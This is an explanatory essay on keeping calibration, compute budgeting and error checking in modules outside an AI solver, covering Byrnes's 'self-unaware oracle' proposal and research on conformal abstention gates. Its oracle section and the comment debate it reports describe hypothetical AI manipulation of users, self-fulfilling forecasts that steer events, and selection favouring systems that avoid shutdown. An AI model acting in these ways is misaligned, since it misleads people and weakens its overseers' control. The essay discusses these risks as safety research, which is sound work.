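# Keeping Calibration, Compute Budgeting and Error Checking Outside a Solver That Has No Model of Itself

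## What would it mean for a solver to know nothing of itself?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of a thinking process. People do it when they doubt an answer, decide to spend another hour on a problem or reread a calculation for slips, and many AI systems now do some of it too. One proposal for safer AI moves this work from the part of a system that solves problems to separate modules. The solver would then not need to represent anything about itself. Proponents hope that such a solver could not scheme to protect itself or to manipulate its users, since both seem to require knowing that one exists.

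In a system for proving theorems, for example, a mathematician enters a statement, and a *solver*, the component that produces answers, writes a candidate proof. A *controller* gives the solver ten minutes, then decides whether to allow ten more or try a different solver. A *calibration wrapper* compares the statement and the candidate with the solver's past record and estimates the chance that the proof is correct at, say, 70 percent. If that estimate falls below a set threshold, an *abstention gate* withholds the answer. Finally, a *verifier* checks the solver's output. In mathematics, the verifier can be a formal checker, a program that applies fixed logical rules to every line. The solver receives a statement and returns text, and it doesn't need to be given the time limit, the estimated chance of success or the verifier's result.

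The outside modules do three jobs. Calibration attaches probabilities to answers so that, for example, about 70 percent of the answers given a 70 percent probability are correct. Compute budgeting sets how much computation each problem gets. Error checking looks for mistakes in partial or finished answers.

Moving calibration, compute budgeting and error checking into outside modules removes one reason for a solver to have a model of itself, but whether it has one anyway is a separate factual question. A student taking an exam still knows who is taking it, even though an invigilator keeps the time, an examiner marks the script, and the school's records may predict the grade better than the student could.

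### Some machine-learning terms

Most of the solvers discussed here are neural networks, and many are language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text and can then write proofs, programs or plans. A network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its *hidden states* are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, and they differ from one input to the next. A model is *frozen* when training no longer changes its weights. A *probe* is a small separate predictor that researchers train to read some property from the hidden states, such as whether the coming answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

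Self-supervised learning hides part of the data and adjusts the network's weights to better predict the hidden part. It usually does this by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the last prediction. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, something gives the result a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

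### The level that solves and the level that supervises

AI researchers separated solving from supervising well before language models. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, describe three levels. At the ground level, an agent acts in its environment. At the object level, it takes in perceptions and reasons about which actions to pick. The meta level reasons about that reasoning. It receives information about the object level, which they call monitoring, and sends instructions back, which they call control. In the theorem-proving system, the wrapper and the verifier do the monitoring, and the controller sends the instructions.

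Their basic example of control is a planner that always has a current best plan and can improve it with more time. The meta level compares the expected benefit of another round of planning with the harm from delay, then either starts another round or lets the agent act. As Cox and Raja point out, this decision needs no perception of the outside world. It does need an estimate of how much the plan is likely to improve, which is a fact about the planner.

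Monitoring can be shallow or deep. Shlomo Zilberstein's systems kept statistical profiles of past choices and how well they had turned out. Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program by Cox and Ram, recorded its own decisions as it tried to explain odd events in a story. When an explanation failed, a learning component used this record to work out why the reasoning had gone wrong and set new learning goals. Anyone with a log of results can keep a statistical profile, but diagnosing errors as Meta-AQUA did requires a readable record of the reasoning.

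Cox and Raja also hold that an agent in a complex physical and social world "must have a model of itself", covering its capacities and its relations to other agents. They place that model at the meta level and picture both levels inside one agent. *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning* (Anderson and Oates, 2007) gives a looser definition, in which a component X monitors and controls a component Y when X receives information about Y's state and sends instructions back to it. X and Y may be the same component. The safety proposal makes them separate and also requires that Y have no model of itself, which neither definition requires.

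Separate supervisors of this sort are not new. In the book version of their manifesto, in *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja describe the Meta-Cognitive Loop of Schmill and colleagues, a plug-in component meant to make many kinds of system less brittle when something fails. They also complain that researchers use different words for one concept and one word for different concepts, and they quote Ann Brown's description of metacognition research as a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage".

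### Three things called a self-model

"Self-model" is one of the words that need splitting. It can refer to competence information, to self-monitoring or to a self-concept.

*Competence information* is information that predicts where a solver succeeds or fails, whether or not anything represents it as being about "me". Suppose an algebra program stores a table of its success rates by type of equation and prints the matching rate beside each answer. The table may predict the program's failures very well, but its entry for quartic equations stays the same however badly the current attempt is going. The program therefore does no *self-monitoring*, which would mean using signals about the state of its own current computation.

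A root-finding routine monitors itself. It approaches the solution of an equation by repeated guesses, measures how far the last guess moved, and stops when the movement becomes tiny. But nothing in the routine represents a program, a computer or a user. It has no *self-concept*, a representation of itself as a particular system that exists in the world and affects it. Meta-AQUA looks like a far richer case of self-monitoring without a self-concept. It inspected its own reasoning closely enough to diagnose it, but it took no actions at the ground level, and the only actors it perceived were characters in stories.

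Having one of these kinds of self-knowledge doesn't guarantee having another. For example, a chatbot whose instructions give its name, its maker and the fact that it is a language model could have a usable self-concept but be unable to tell which sums it gets wrong.

Fears about manipulation and self-preservation mainly concern a solver's self-concept. Competence information and self-monitoring matter more for how well it works. A designer who wants a solver that "knows nothing of itself" must therefore decide how much of this to remove.

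### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

In July 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes posted *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* on the forum LessWrong, with a warning to treat it as preliminary brainstorming. It describes an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions. The oracle would learn by self-supervised prediction from something like the whole internet, and in doing so would build a world-model, an internal representation of what exists and what tends to follow from what. Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if neither it, nor any part of it, nor any of its consequences are "specially-flagged entities in its world model". A traditional reinforcement-learning agent is not self-unaware, because its models contain a special concept of its own actions.

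Under this definition, the oracle can still know a good deal, even about its own hardware and code. Suppose it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from the news that an AI project uses that machine, and may even read the project's source code. It will model the project like anything else, without concluding that the project is "me", because its world-model contains nothing for the word to refer to. Byrnes compares this with Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", arguing that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person perspective. He also rules out self-monitoring, at least inside the world-model, so the oracle can consolidate its knowledge of anthropology without representing that it is doing so. It could still have third-person information about its competence, since a published table of the Mexican oracle's error rates would be one more fact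 about the world.

Such a system has no notion of an input channel or of someone asking it something, so the operators cannot talk to it. Instead, they write ordinary, unintelligent interface code that searches the world-model. To look for a cancer cure, the code requests the most probable scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. The program computes the scenario, writes it to disk and stops. If the scenario shows a university scientist combining an immune therapy with a blood therapy, the operators then combine the two themselves.

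Repeated use complicates this. Once newspapers have covered the first cure, the oracle's forecasts will include a famous oracle in Mexico, and the next answer may describe scientists who consult it. If the world-model wrongly portrayed that oracle as manipulative, the answer could be manipulative too. Byrnes thought such a specific error extremely unlikely, but he still advised restricting queries to discoveries by groups with no access to any AI oracle.

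Byrnes states the safety argument most clearly in his replies to comments. To steer the world through its outputs, a system needs to represent both what it is doing ("I wrote '0' into register X") and the effects, such as programmers reading the register and changing their behaviour. It can then learn how its decisions cause outside events. Byrnes proposed cutting off the system's knowledge of itself but not its knowledge of the world. If its world-model doesn't include its own decisions, the system can't connect them to outcomes, so on this argument it cannot plan to deceive anyone or to keep itself running.

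He found one failure that remains. If asked for a future without cancer, the oracle might describe a plague that kills everybody, or a promising drug that has the same effect, without mentioning that effect. He proposed checking that the scenario is not outlandishly improbable and asking follow-up questions about lifespan, the environment and how the drug acts in cells. He thought the answers might be wrong but would not be manipulative.

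To enforce the separation, Byrnes suggested labeling some variables as world-model and others as self-knowledge, then proving that the two never mix. This is similar to type-checking, which confirms before a program runs that values of one kind never appear where another kind belongs. Information about the physical machine can still leak into the world-model, for example if a result depends on the timing of hardware events. Byrnes regarded such leaks as a problem for hardware and software security.

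The flags suit code that people write by hand. A trained network's hidden states are learned and unlabelled, so a checker would have nothing to check until somebody found out which of them carry self-knowledge. Byrnes offered a toy alternative that he called unrealistic. Programmers list a vast number of candidate world-models, none of which contains a "me", and a simple procedure raises or lowers the probability of each as data comes in, until it settles on one. This guarantees self-unawareness by construction, but the programmers must specify the candidates in advance. Byrnes said he was "still trying to understand" how to program a strict separation and whether a strong world-modeller could have one.

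Byrnes's correction about Solomonoff induction shows the same gap. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have generated the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could carry it out. Byrnes had used it as an example of self-unawareness, arguing that a hypothetical computer running the method on the internet's data would never arrive at the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". A commenter called this a weird case, because the method is uncomputable and considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them could be the method itself. Byrnes replied that a self-model need not be an exact copy. People have a sense of self without simulating themselves, and a program could correctly believe that it runs on some hardware somewhere. After further thought, he added a note that he had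 got the example wrong. The hypercomputer only picks a predictive program, and whether that program is self-unaware is "not so obvious".

The correction applies equally to trained networks. Gradient descent is a simple procedure that finds a complicated program, and we can learn little about what the program represents from the simplicity of the procedure. Byrnes made this distinction himself when he called the training procedure well understood but said he was "loath to say anything about" the resulting world-model, which is the part that has to be self-unaware.

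### Objections and replies

The commenter who questioned the Solomonoff example also objected more broadly that nobody knows how to build such a system. Predictors often do better when they know they affect the world, so a search for good predictors may well find one with that knowledge. Byrnes had also listed an algorithm resembling the human neocortex among his examples, and humans are self-aware. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of agency, and doubted only whether anyone could build one. Byrnes replied that they agreed.

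A commenter with experience of selling advertising data thought it close to hopeless to remove everything about a system from the data it receives. The company involved had scrubbed its records to the legal standard and later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that scrubbing would be very hard, which was his reason for letting the data in and blocking self-knowledge inside the machine.

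Another objection accepts that the solver knows nothing of itself but denies that this makes it safe. A commenter pointed out that evolution has no awareness, yet it produces things that preserve themselves, because whatever fails to survive disappears. Prediction projects could be selected in the same way. If some happen to have biases that make their owners less likely to shut them down, those are the projects that will still be running in ten years, even if no predictor ever represented its own survival. Byrnes first replied that a self-unaware oracle would take self-preserving actions no more often than chance. He compared the engineers' choices to those of a camera company that copies the features it likes into its next model, which nobody considers dangerous.

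Later in the thread, Byrnes distinguished "Level-1" optimisation, in which a system such as a bacterium stumbles on a useful action and then repeats it, from "Level-2" optimisation, in which a system such as a person finds the action by foresight. He conceded that Level-1 optimisation through real-world pathways always occurs, but defended the narrower claim that only Level-2 optimisation is unusually dangerous. A commenter countered with an imaginary program whose only goal is to have zeros in memory. It accidentally gets through a security hole, floods the internet to get replies full of zeros, and eventually kills all life with radiation. The story needs a great deal of luck at each step, as the commenter admitted. The same commenter also recalled a program that beat its competitors by taking so much memory that too little was left for them, which is a more modest and more persuasive example.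 Selection without awareness can plausibly produce nuisances and biases. The thread contains no convincing route from there to catastrophe, but also no proof that none exists.

Some readers doubted that any separation exists between a program and the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes "dualistic" agents, theoretical constructions that stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Real computers are part of the world they model, and a commenter cited this work to argue that the separation is only an assumption in somebody's model. Byrnes answered with the example of a chess program. In what he called "Algorithm Land", the program searches for a brilliant move. In the "Real World", transistors switch on and off, and nothing in them corresponds to the move's brilliance. The program has no model of the world, so it cannot make plans that involve the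 world. But Byrnes had left out programs with world-models to keep the example simple, and his oracle has one. Its separation from the world still depends on its never linking what it computes to what happens outside.

A commenter also questioned whether self-knowledge is the right thing to remove. The commenter considers a system an agent if it chooses its actions by their predicted consequences. A system that picks its text for the text's effects is therefore an agent whether or not its memory contains the sentence "I am running on this specific computer", and storing that sentence would not turn another system into one. Byrnes found this "very reasonable" but remained unsure what might happen once a model-builder includes itself in its models. If the commenter is right, the lack of a self-concept protects people only to the extent that it stops a solver from choosing outputs for their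 effects, and designers might do better to block such choices directly.

Unwanted influence can also arise without any self-concept. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a later post on the same forum, describes a case with two predictors. Predictor A drafts a story of the future and revises it until it is as plausible as possible. A has evidence that predictor B is almost always right, and that an important person will soon consult B and act on the forecast. Any draft in which B is wrong looks implausible, so A changes B's forecast to fit the events. The new forecast changes what the person does, which changes the events, so A keeps revising until it reaches a forecast that causes the events it predicts. The post's author acknowledged in the comments that this was not certain to happen. The suggested remedy is to ask only for predictions that assume everyone ignores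 such predictors, which is close to the restriction Byrnes had placed on his queries.

Sixteen days after the original July post, Byrnes posted *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, in which he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle and relied on other constraints, including training data fixed in advance and a frozen world-model. He also thought that cutting off reflective information might make a good world-model harder to build, because it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He had raised a similar drawback in the July post. Without a reward, the system might need some other mechanism to direct its attention to the parts of the world that call for extra accuracy, and he expected programmers to add that by hand. An outside controller allocates a solver's computing time in much the same way.

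## Can an outside wrapper tell when a frozen solver is likely to be wrong?

Calibration requires less from the solver than the other two outside jobs. A calibration wrapper needs a score for each answer and a record of which past answers were right. That record is information about the solver's competence, and it stays in the wrapper.

An outside wrapper may produce well-calibrated probabilities without being able to pick out the solver's wrong answers, or it may pick them out even though its probabilities are badly off.

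### Calibration and discrimination

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p, a fraction p of the answers given that probability are correct. No finite set of answers can test this at every p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by probability and, in each bin, measure the gap between the average probability and the fraction correct. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

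Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The *Brier score*, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

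Suppose a solver answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Three imaginary wrappers could score its answers like this:

| Wrapper | Probabilities | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.500 | 0.240 |
| Informative | 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 15% for the other 40 (6 right) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 |
| Overconfident | 99% for every right answer, 90% for every wrong one | 0.366 | 1.000 | 0.324 |

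The constant wrapper is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help decide which answers to recheck. The overconfident wrapper has the worst probabilities of the three, yet a gate that withheld every answer scored below 95 percent would remove every error. A designer with a record of past results could also correct its probabilities by changing the 90 percent scores to 0. Changing the constant wrapper's scores in this way would not help identify errors, because they are all the same.

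### Rescaling the solver's scores

A classifier, a network that picks one answer from a fixed list, usually computes a raw number called a *logit* for each option. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. With logits of 2 and 0, the first option gets e² / (e² + 1), or about 88 percent.

*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by one number, T, before this step. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the first option's probability falls to 73 percent. It is still the most probable option, so accuracy doesn't change. To choose T, the designer runs the frozen solver on a few hundred or thousand problems that it did not train on and whose answers are known, and saves the logits. The designer then finds the value of T that gives the correct answers the highest overall likelihood. Guo and colleagues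 could find T in a fraction of a second.

*Platt scaling*, the older method, converts a score z to σ(az + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The designer fits a, which stretches the scores, and b, which shifts them, to the same kind of record. *Isotonic regression* sorts past answers by score and fits a staircase that never goes down. If a group of higher-scoring answers has a lower success rate than the group just below it, the method merges the two groups and assigns them their combined success rate. It can follow any rising curve, not only an S-shaped one, but it needs more data than Platt scaling to be reliable.

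Guo and colleagues tested these methods on image and text classifiers. A 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5 percent. Isotonic regression reduced this to 5.0 percent and temperature scaling to 1.3 percent. A more flexible version of Platt scaling, with a matrix of adjustable numbers, overfitted the small record and raised the ECE to 25.5 percent. Temperature scaling probably works so well with only one adjustable number because overconfidence has a fairly uniform cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower its loss by making it more confident.

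A language model that writes free text has no short list of options, so the wrapper needs another source for its score. It can average the log-probabilities of the words in the answer. It can also sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ (*semantic entropy*), which uses only the solver's outputs, or train a probe on the solver's hidden states, which requires access to them. Another method, P(True), prompts the solver to judge whether its answer is correct and uses the probability it gives to "true" or "yes". This returns to the solver some of the checking that the split was meant to move out. Platt scaling or isotonic regression can then turn any of these scores into a probability.

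### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers instead of one probability, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which uses a fitted model and a separate calibration set.

The designer chooses a score that is high when an answer fits the problem badly, for example one minus the probability the solver gives to that answer. The wrapper computes this score for the correct answer to each of n calibration problems and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For an error target α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 calibration problems and a 10 percent target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.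 If that score is 0.85, the wrapper's set for a new problem contains every answer that the solver gives a probability of at least 15 percent.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new problem comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among them. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct answer. This argument does not depend on how good the solver is or how it learned. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that the method can calibrate any given predictor, whatever data it was trained on. The method therefore suits a frozen solver.

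The quality of the score determines whether the sets are useful. With random scores the guarantee still holds, but only because the sets contain enough random answers to include the right one 90 percent of the time. The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets, so any particular calibration set gives a somewhat higher or lower figure. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually keeps the figure between 88 and 92 percent. With 99 cases, the same formula gives a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

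A mathematician who wants one proof has little use for a set of candidates. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the guarantee for sets from a guarantee about the error rate among the single answers a system chooses to give. Only the second directly helps an abstention gate, and it requires a different calculation.

### Setting an abstention gate

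In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for withholding answers, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The rule weighs the loss from an error against the loss from giving no answer. Suppose a wrong proof wastes ten hours of a mathematician's time and a withheld proof wastes one. If the chance of error is e, releasing the proof wastes 10e hours on average, so the wrapper should withhold it when e is above 10 percent. In general, the cut-off is the loss from withholding divided by the loss from an error. The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the wrapper estimates a 5 percent chance of error when the true chance is 30 percent, it will release proofs it should withhold.

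Designers often can't quantify how bad an error is, so they look instead at the trade-off between *coverage*, the fraction of problems the system answers, and *risk*, the fraction of those answers that are wrong. This approach is called selective prediction. Raising the gate's threshold usually lowers both. The informative wrapper in the table could answer 60 percent of the questions with a risk of 10 percent, while the constant wrapper would have a risk of about 40 percent at any coverage. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare gates with an ideal gate that releases every right answer before any wrong one. If the solver is right 60 percent of the time, the ideal gate makes no errors up to 60 percent coverage. At 80 percent coverage, its risk is 25 percent, because it has run out of right answers to release.

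To meet a target risk, the designer tests thresholds on a calibration set. For each threshold, the designer counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then uses a standard binomial calculation to find an upper bound on the true error rate at a chosen confidence level. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a procedure in which the designer starts with a strict threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops before the bound exceeds the target. Certifying a 10 percent target at 95 percent confidence requires at least 29 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) adapts the idea to long texts, where the system can make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of withholding the whole text. Over 500 runs per dataset, the risk was close to the target.

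### Tests on language models

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set gates of this kind on three small language models in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They randomly split 1,172 multiple-choice science questions in half, one half for calibration and the other for testing, and repeated the split 500 times. The score was the probability the model gave its chosen option, and the target was at most 10 percent error at 95 percent confidence.

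| Model | Error rate with no gate | Error rate with gate | Coverage with gate | Trials over the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 7.0% | 84.9% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.7% | 69.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 5.4% | 29.4% | 9.4% |

The gates worked on average, though Gemma's could release fewer than a third of the answers because the model spread its probability over several options even when it was right. The last column should have stayed at 5 percent or below. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration sets. Two features of the test probably also contributed. They counted a violation whenever the error rate on about 586 test questions exceeded 10 percent, which can happen by luck even if the long-run rate is lower. They also tried 100 thresholds and took the loosest that passed, without stopping at the first failure, which gave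 bad thresholds more chances to pass by accident.

Designers can also train the solver itself to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared this with an outside gate on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions to be answered from memory. One of the trained methods, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. A model trained this way answers a fixed share of questions, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted the gate to answer the same share and compared the error rates.

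TruthRL at first did better than a gate on the original, untrained solver. Zhang and colleagues separated the improvement in answers due to training from the share of withheld questions that the original solver would have got wrong. That share averaged 84.6 percent for a gate using semantic entropy and 84.3 percent for TruthRL over the nine combinations of model and question set, so TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the solver for accuracy alone and put a probe gate around it. At TruthRL's coverage, the average risk was 31.5 percent for the probe gate on the original solver, 26.9 percent for TruthRL and 26.0 percent for the probe gate on the accuracy-trained solver.

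Over three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the accuracy-trained solver with its gate had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models the gated solver was 0.3 points worse on average, so the two approaches look about equal. The gate is much easier to adjust. Changing one number moves it to any coverage, while retraining TruthRL with a different reward moved its coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine settings.

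This is good evidence that the decision to abstain can be made outside the solver, at least for short factual questions. It doesn't show that the solver has no model of itself, since the best gates took their signal from the solver's hidden states or from repeated samples, and the same gates could be used with a solver that has a detailed self-model. On average, about a quarter of the answers released at these coverages were still wrong.

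The choice of confidence score can matter more than anything done with the score afterwards. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a gate on Qwen-7B that had to keep the error rate on science questions to 10 percent. The gate could release answers to 0.9 percent of the questions when it scored answers by their average log-probability, and to 46.3 percent when it used the model's check of its own answer. Self-checking helped much less on a set of questions that tests for common misconceptions, where the total log-probability of the answer worked better.

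### Why rescaling cannot improve a ranking

None of the rescaling methods can change how the answers rank, because each applies a strictly monotone function, one that always gives a higher output for a higher input. A gate that releases the top 60 percent of answers will release the same ones after Platt scaling as before (provided a is positive), and AUROC doesn't change either. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves the same point for language models that score several candidate answers to one question. Rescaling can correct the level of the scores but can't change which candidate scores highest.

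Isotonic regression can make the gate slightly worse, because it gives the same probability to all answers within a range of scores, and the gate must break those ties arbitrarily. Temperature scaling can slightly change the order of answers when there are more than two options. Suppose one question has logits of 3, 2 and −10, and another has 3, 1 and 1. At temperature 1, the top answers have probabilities of 73 and 79 percent, so the second question looks safer. At temperature 2, they have 62 and 58 percent, so the first looks safer. Rabanser and Papernot explain that such changes can bring small gains. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the distance from the ideal gate almost unchanged.

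To rank answers better, a wrapper needs information beyond the solver's raw score. Rabanser and Papernot got their largest improvement by averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, and a predictor that reads hidden states can also reorder the answers. Even knowing only the type of problem can help. If answers scored at 80 percent are right 90 percent of the time in algebra but 50 percent of the time in geometry, a separate calibration curve for each subject will rank those algebra answers above the geometry answers.

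### Averages over cases

A conformal guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so it can still fail for a particular group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90 and 10 percent of the population. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller, they still satisfy a 90 percent coverage guarantee. In the theorem-proving system, the smaller group might be the hard problems that the mathematician most wanted help with.

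A 90 percent guarantee for each individual problem would be better, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that this is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), the only general solution is to return every possible answer. Roughly, the calibration set will almost never contain the exact problem at hand, so no number of successes on other problems can rule out a failure on this one.

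The wrapper can provide guarantees for groups that the designer names in advance by calibrating each group separately, but this requires more data and reduces coverage. Salem and colleagues tried separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, with a correction for testing several groups at once. They saw no violations for Qwen or Llama in 500 trials, but Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9 to 47.8 percent and Llama's from 69.5 to 47.5 percent.

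### When the problems change

Calibration curves and conformal thresholds both assume that new problems resemble the old ones. If the new problems are harder, the correct answer's score is no longer equally likely to land in each of the 100 positions. It tends to land near the top, above the threshold, so the sets miss the correct answer more often than they should. Gates fail for the same reason. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of question groups between calibration and testing, the standard gate exceeded its limit in up to 47 percent of trials. Rabanser and Papernot found that corrupted images, and scans from a different hospital, pushed gates further from the ideal, so a change in the data can make the ranking less accurate as well as the probabilities.

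The wrapper can correct for some shifts by reweighting its calibration cases. Suppose half the scans in a calibration set show infants, but in practice only 5 percent will. If each kind of scan is as hard to read as before, the wrapper can restore the guarantee by giving the infant cases less weight and the adult cases more. To do this, it must know how the mix has changed. For gradual drift, the wrapper can give recent cases more weight, and Angelopoulos and Bates bound how far the guarantee can fall. If every old case comes from a distribution that differs from the new one by at most 5 percentage points in the probability of any event, a 90 percent guarantee falls to about 80 percent in the worst case.

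The solver can change too, which is one reason to keep it frozen. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points but often made Llama's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted to the new hidden states stayed fairly stable. Any update to the solver therefore means rechecking the wrapper and perhaps replacing it.

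If a predictor still ranks answers well on new questions, recalibrating it on a small sample of them can correct its probabilities. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) took a predictor trained on the records of many solvers on one set of questions and applied it to another. Its ECE on the new questions was 0.105, against 0.023 for a predictor trained on them directly. Fitting a smooth correction curve to 5 percent of the new data cut the ECE to 0.031. AUROC stayed at 0.896 because the correction changed only the level of the scores, not their order. The directly trained predictor's AUROC was 0.895, so the ranking had needed little improvement. If the ranking had been poor, the curve would have produced calibrated probabilities that were of little use to a gate.

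These repairs need fresh problems with known answers, and somebody has to notice that the old record no longer applies. A formal checker can label thousands of new proofs overnight. For a business plan or a medical forecast, the labels may take months to arrive, and until then the wrapper will keep assigning probabilities to new problems based on the old record.

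## Does a solver hold information about its own errors that outsiders lack?

Many wrappers score an answer using the solver's probabilities, its hidden states, or its reply when asked whether the answer is right. Banning the solver from assessing itself would let more errors through unless outsiders could match that information.

There are two kinds of outsider. A *text observer* sees the questions, the solver's answers and a record of which answers were right. A *state reader* also sees the solver's hidden states. The solver has those states too, but it can report only what training has taught it to put into words.

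*Privileged knowledge* is information about a solver's correctness that is in its internal states and an outside observer cannot recover. Researchers usually mean an observer who can't see those states. For example, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to something if the model can reliably recover it from its internal states but an observer who knows only the input and output texts cannot. A state reader may still be able to recover such information.

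Having information is also different from being able to report it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between what a system contains, what it uses when it keeps or drops a conclusion, and what it can draw on to judge its own reasoning.

### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao and colleagues trained two language models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict which questions each of them would get right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. In one version the predictor saw the question but not the answer, so it couldn't use greater knowledge of the subject to grade the answer. Llama predicted its own successes with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little or no privileged information about whether their own answers are correct.

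These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Llama answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always guessed "right" would do about as well as either model. AUROC is more informative here, because a constant guess scores only 0.5.

| Solver | Predictor | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC from question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
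| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen predicts both solvers better than Llama does, and averaging over the two solvers cancels out this general advantage. From the question alone, the average AUROC is 0.755 when a model predicts itself and 0.743 when it predicts the other. In two pairs of smaller models in the same study, self-prediction also leads, by 0.009 and 0.005. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they could also reflect a weak private signal. Once the predictors see the answers, self-prediction scores lower, at 0.813 against 0.830, because Qwen is much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers.

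Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge one another's answers without training them for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best judge, but it was least accurate on its own answers. Gemma3-4B had an AUROC of 0.587 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.822 on the same answers. One plausible reason is that a solver's errors often look right given what it knows, so an outsider with different knowledge has an advantage in spotting them.

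### One predictor for eight solvers

If a predictor gains little from being the solver, one predictor can serve many solvers and learn from all their records. Xiao and colleagues built such a predictor, which they call a *generalized correctness model*, by training Qwen3-8B on roughly 10,000 examples from each of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each example included the question, the name of the model that answered, its full response, and "yes" or "no" for whether the response was right. To score a new answer, the wrapper reads the probability that the predictor assigns to "yes".

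Xiao and colleagues compared the shared predictor with eight separate predictors, each trained on one solver's record, using the same total amount of data. The shared predictor's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average, and its accuracy was higher for every solver. Calibration was about equal, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.026.

The shared predictor is much better calibrated than a solver's own confidence, but its gain over a predictor trained on a single solver's record is smaller. When Llama3-70B judged its own answers without training for the task, its ECE was 0.200 and its AUROC 0.584. The shared predictor, a much smaller model, had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.849 on the same solver. An abstention gate with a 5 percent risk limit had 30.0 percent more coverage with the shared predictor than with Llama's own confidence, and 10.8 percent more than with a predictor trained on a single solver's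 record. On Phi-3-mini, a solver missing from its training data, the shared predictor had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own record.

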